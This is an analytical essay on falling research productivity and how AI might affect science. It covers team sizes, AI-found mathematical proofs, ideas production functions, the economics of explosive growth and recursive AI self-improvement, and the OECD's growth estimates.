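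Team size is more promising, given the worry that large teams are less original. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams using AI had on average 1.33 (19%) fewer members. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024, found that teams using generative AI were smaller than teams using older kinds of AI. Older methods often required a computer scientist on the team, whereas anyone can use a chatbot. Generative AI also spread more evenly across disciplines. This is consistent with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because a tool can reach every discipline and still draw each one towards its most data-rich topics.

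Nolan hoped that AI would help large teams collaborate, but it may instead be making them less necessary. Most of the reduction in team size comes from junior scientists, whose average number per team fell by 31%, from 2.89 to 1.99, while the number of established scientists fell by only 11%. Smaller teams are less of an improvement if they train fewer future team leaders.

Agrawal and his co-authors add that the gains vary by stage and field. AI has helped most with design, where there are too many possibilities to search by hand and plenty of data to learn from. One system, GNoME, screened over two million possible crystal structures and picked out 380 000 that should be stable, though someone still has to make and test them. They also cite Cavalli's finding that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because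 they needed people to check and interpret its predictions.

A widely cited paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that AI greatly increased the number of new materials that a company's scientists discovered. This would have been the most direct evidence that AI speeds up discovery in a company, but MIT disowned the paper in May 2025.

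### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI could hold back scientific progress. They wrote that science produces ever more papers without a matching increase in progress, and that the number of papers is partly to blame. Researchers can pay attention to only so many papers, so they fall back on famous ones and overlook new ideas. If so, using AI to make papers easier to write would add more papers without giving researchers more attention to spend on them.

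This part of the argument depends on overproduction being a cause of the decline, which nobody has established. Some of the evidence cited for a slowdown, such as the fall in "disruptive" papers, is also disputed. But the OECD's work gives other reasons for concern that don't depend on why progress has slowed.

AI can introduce errors into research, because scientists are often poor programmers and reviewers rarely check their code. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before generative AI. AI may also be very good at supplying corrections that make a bad theory predict accurately, which can lead scientists to keep the theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict their movements well because they kept adding small corrections, and greater accuracy would never have led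 them to put the Sun at the centre.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that solving a problem is valuable largely because people come to understand something along the way. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about structures called foliations that other mathematicians left the field, although many interesting questions remained. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will have the same effect on a much larger scale, by taking away the rewards for understanding a subject.

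A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a copy of the essay appeared, objected that it discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the optimists it criticises mean very different future systems. The objection is fair for the claims about errors, since better models should make fewer errors and could find other people's. It is weaker against the argument about understanding, which becomes more pressing as AI improves.

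Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri argue that automation removes some routine laboratory tasks but creates others, such as supervising robots and cleaning data. This work usually falls to junior researchers and does little for their careers. Young scientists may also miss the chance to learn how a technique works once a machine performs it, as may have happened when statistical software made it easy to run tests without understanding them. The evidence comes mainly from earlier waves of automation and from synthetic biology, so it shows that these drawbacks exist but not whether they outweigh the benefits.

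They also observe that people who promote a technology tend to look for urgent problems that only it can solve. Nolan's chapter is somewhat open to this criticism. He matches causes of the decline with uses of AI but never considers whether something else would work better. If citation counts encourage timid research, universities could stop relying on them in hiring. If drug research lacks good disease models, governments could fund their development. To Nolan's credit, he gave both Scannell and Flanagan's team space in the book to explain why AI might disappoint.

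### The mathematics of 2026

The clearest case of AI overcoming the difficulty of finding new results is in pure mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had remained unproven since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

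A month earlier, the company Axiom Math had announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15 000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, finished the work in 24 days and found some errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. The project involved a huge amount of checking that few people would have wanted to do, though the theorem itself wasn't new.

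These results weaken the idea that research must slow down as fewer discoveries remain to be made. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproved because it was so hard, and AI brought it within reach.

Whether people can understand proofs found by machines remains an open question. Nobody can read a proof of 17 million lines. However, Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a version of 76 000 lines that had appeared within five days of the original. The first proof a machine finds needn't be the one people learn from, though it is too early to know how much mathematicians will learn from either version.

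The 2023 book described several limits on AI that no longer hold. Hector Zenil and Ross King wrote that statistical machine learning handles logical inference poorly, and that more computing power alone would not fix this. Byun and Stuhlmüller saw no guarantee, as of early 2022, that language models would help substantially with research. More recent authors have also been too cautious. When Agrawal and his co-authors finished their paper in January 2026, the best AI systems scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Agrawal and his co-authors expected people to keep an advantage in judgement across a wide range of fields. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

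Other limits described in the book are less affected. Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that AI could not formulate its own goals, and Zenil and King wrote that it could not ask interesting research questions or design proper experiments. The two mathematical results don't test these claims, because people chose both problems long ago. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end.

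Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can do nearly all of the work, including the checking, so the share of the cost that AI can remove in the earlier calculation is close to 100%. Some experimental fields may come fairly close. Nolan mentions a laboratory robot that carries out 100 000 experiments a year, and testing is much less of a bottleneck for a chemist who can work at that speed. But reasoning cannot shorten a 52-week trial of a lung drug.

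Better reasoning could still help medicine a great deal if it led to better disease models or better choices of drug target, since Scannell thinks these steps hold drug research back. AI would need reliable biological data to do this, and much of that data doesn't exist yet and would have to come from new experiments.

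## What does declining research productivity imply for transformative AI?

Some economists and AI researchers think that AI could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by multiplying its growth rate. They call this transformative AI. The OECD's overview chapter contains no forecast of it, and only one sentence draws on the economic literature about it. In that sentence, Nolan writes that, in theory, growth from more productive research should be "more lasting" than growth from automating the production of final goods, which can raise the growth rate only once, citing a 2020 version of a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. Others have connected falling research productivity to transformative AI more broadly.

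A later version of the review is Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. A press article, *Eureka all day long*, explains the contrast they draw. If machines did all production work but technology did not improve, the economy would settle at a constant growth rate that depended on how much output people reinvested in machines. Growth could keep speeding up only if AI also improved technology. Nolan's sentence doesn't mention that the extra growth from more productive research can fade too if each advance makes the next one harder, which matters a great deal for his own argument.

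### The ideas production function

Economists describe this with an ideas production function, which relates the growth of technology to research effort and to the level technology has already reached:

growth rate of *A* = *S*^lambda × *A*^(−beta)

(A constant that sets the units is left out.) *A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort. Lambda measures how much researchers gain from working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if lambda is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if lambda is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Beta is the rate at which research productivity falls as technology advances, and a beta of zero means it doesn't fall.

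Bloom and colleagues set lambda to 1 and estimate a beta of about 3.1 for the American economy and 0.2 for computer chips. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor density grew by 35% a year, and 6.8/35 is about 0.2.

Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the whole economy, but chips have a much lower beta because they improved so quickly. Doubling transistor density lowers research productivity by only about 13%, while doubling the economy's TFP lowers it by nearly 90%.

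### If AI gives research a single boost

Suppose AI doubles the output of every researcher and then never improves, while research effort keeps growing as before. Economic growth from better technology doubles at first, but the faster advance in technology also makes research productivity fall faster, so growth slows again. With a beta of 3.1, growth is about a third above its old rate after 13 years, and TFP is 14% higher than it would have been. Eventually growth returns to its old rate, with TFP 2^(1/3.1) = 1.25 times as high as it would have been.

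The same boost to chip research would eventually multiply transistor density by 2^(1/0.2) = 32, which is five doublings, or ten years of Moore's law. For the whole economy, the extra 25% is about 13 years of growth. In both cases, the boost puts technology ahead by as many years as research productivity takes to halve.

A quarter more output from the same labour and capital would be an enormous benefit, but it would not be transformative in the sense above. A smaller boost to research productivity, of 10%, would eventually add about 3% to TFP.

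### If better technology supplies more research

The result can be very different if AI does the research itself. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In the simplest case research effort rises in proportion to technology, so *A* can replace *S* in the equation:

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(lambda − beta)

Growth now speeds up only if lambda is greater than beta. With lambda at 1, the economy-wide beta of 3.1 is too high, and each doubling of technology would cut the growth rate by more than three quarters. With the chip beta of 0.2, each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 74%. Research productivity fell in both cases, so a fall alone doesn't show whether an explosion is possible.

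Chip progress has not exploded in this way because people did the research, and companies had to hire more of them. The calculation describes what would happen if doubling the number of transistors on a chip also doubled the number of chip designers.

A quicker version of the test doesn't need separate values for lambda and beta. If growth has been roughly steady, the test is whether technology has grown faster than research effort. It has for chips, where transistor density grew by 35% a year and effort by about 7%, but not for the American economy, where TFP grew by less than 2% a year and effort by more than 4%. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to judge whether AI research could set off an explosion, but mainly argues that limits on parallel research could delay one. In the equation, if lambda for chips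 is 0.5, the same history implies a beta of about 0.1. Each doubling of technology then raises growth by about a third instead of 74%, so the explosion still comes, but later.

### If AI can also build capital

The economy-wide beta fails only if we assume that nothing but technology feeds back into research, and many discussions leave this assumption unstated. But machines that can do most work can also build more machines, and the bigger economy that results can pay for more research even before technology improves.

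In a simple model, output depends on technology, on capital and on inputs that can't grow, such as land and human workers. Let *c* be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, about a third in the economy today. If research is fully automated and receives a fixed share of output, growth keeps speeding up when

lambda / (1 − *c*) > beta

When *c* is one third and lambda is 1, the left side is 1.5, well below 3.1. But it passes 3.1 once *c* exceeds about 0.68. So even with the steep decline that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, explosive growth is still possible if machines take over enough of production as well as research.

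Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI rely on the same mechanism in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They list three possible drivers of a tenfold acceleration in growth: increasing returns once AI workers can multiply as output grows, how fast the number of AI workers could grow, and the gain from automating a lot of work quickly. They consider nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. None seems decisive to them, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident of explosive growth.

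Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a more detailed model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the condition more simply by saying that each dollar spent on running AI has to return more than a dollar of output.

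In one simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the simulation reaches a "singularity", the point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite. No real economy could get there, so the result is best read as a sign that energy or materials would run short, or that the model would stop being accurate.

### Weak links

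Economists' main objection is that tasks depend on one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces this objection to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They found that automating the production of ideas could in principle lead to a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back.

Charles Jones has since developed the argument with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which treats production as a chain of tasks in which a great deal of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make Americans only about 2% richer, just as removing one stage of drug development would save only that stage's share of the cost.

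According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past growth to automation. They estimate that capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's, so every task starts improving faster once machines take it over. But Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up much until machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

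How long this takes depends heavily on the scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

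The real disagreement seems to be about how quickly AI will take over tasks. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but find that they don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti would presumably agree that a process with no human tasks left could run very fast. Past growth is good evidence that bottlenecks matter when automation is gradual, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, since no earlier technology could do most kinds of mental work.

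### Could AI research be the exception?

Most of the recent debate concerns a narrower explosion, in which AI improves its own software. AI research resembles chip research more than research across the whole economy, and software is quick to copy and test. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought it a serious possibility that such self-improvement could produce a "software intelligence explosion" without new hardware.

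*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to apply the test to current data. It starts from an estimate that algorithms need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, which means their efficiency triples. It assumes that research effort, counting both people and computing power, has also tripled each year. On these figures, efficiency and effort have grown at the same rate, which puts AI software exactly on the line between fading and explosive progress.

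But AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model adds to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware, that 6.5-point gain has to multiply research effort by about 2.7, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

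To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. AI had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its effect on engineers' productivity was unclear, so each point had added about 9% to productivity. This is below 15%, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think the figure has been rising.

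The conclusion is fragile. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% per point is enough. However, the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points comes to only about 4% per point. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short note on the paper they co-wrote, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

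### What could stop the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers can make up for scarce computing power fairly easily in one version of the model, but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and four companies over ten years may be too little data.

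An acceleration might also end when the easy improvements run out. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that help pick the lower apples on a tree. The robots save a lot of work but don't get anyone closer to the top. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that end when the parts of research AI can't improve become the constraint.

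The wider economy may also benefit less than the pace of AI research suggests. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but get better much more slowly at messier work. The loop would then speed up AI research and mathematics while most industries changed little.

The usual reply is that money can ease several of these constraints. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower than a purely software one because people have to build the chips and power stations.

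### Is AI research already speeding up?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing over a growing share of AI development to AI, but notes that a system able to build its own successor doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI makes code easier to produce and people therefore use more of it. Thomas Kwa, in one of the *Notes* published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that the eightfold rise nevertheless implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

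The most striking new evidence appeared in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of these results for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by 0.156 a year.

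This doesn't mean that AI research has become seven times as productive, because pretraining is only part of the work. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. AI was therefore not progressing slowly during the slow period in the loss data, so comparing that period with 2026 exaggerates the change.

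In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a less exciting explanation. OpenAI, gw argues, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. This explanation fits the timing well, though it doesn't exclude a contribution from AI.

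Measuring research productivity requires a record of effort as well as progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding. If effort rose faster than progress, research productivity fell during the acceleration, as it did during five decades of Moore's law. To estimate beta, economists would need the companies' annual spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, most of which is unpublished.

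### The economy and the OECD's estimates

The wider economy shows no sign of a growth explosion so far. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. This is consistent with both views, because Jones and Tonetti expect modest growth for years, and those who expect an explosion think it will come only after AI can do far more of the work. Discoveries also take time to reach production, and output per hour rises when companies buy more machines, whether or not technology has improved.

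Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth still vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects predictions that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

The OECD's estimate is near the bottom of this range. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), by the OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, or roughly 2.5% to 6% in total. The estimate is based on how much time AI saves on existing tasks, how many tasks it can help with and how many companies will adopt it, and doesn't include faster research. The OECD's 2026 work on possible AI trajectories up to 2030 doesn't estimate that effect either, since it covers AI's possible capabilities rather than economic growth.

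Leaving out research is strange, because the OECD's 2023 book suggested that speeding up research could be the most valuable use of AI. The omitted effect could also be large. With a beta of 3.1, a tool that doubled research productivity throughout the economy would raise TFP by about 12% within ten years, even without any feedback. That is twice the top of the OECD's range. Nobody has shown that AI can double research productivity outside a few fields, but an estimate that leaves out research isn't evidence that AI's effect on TFP will be small.
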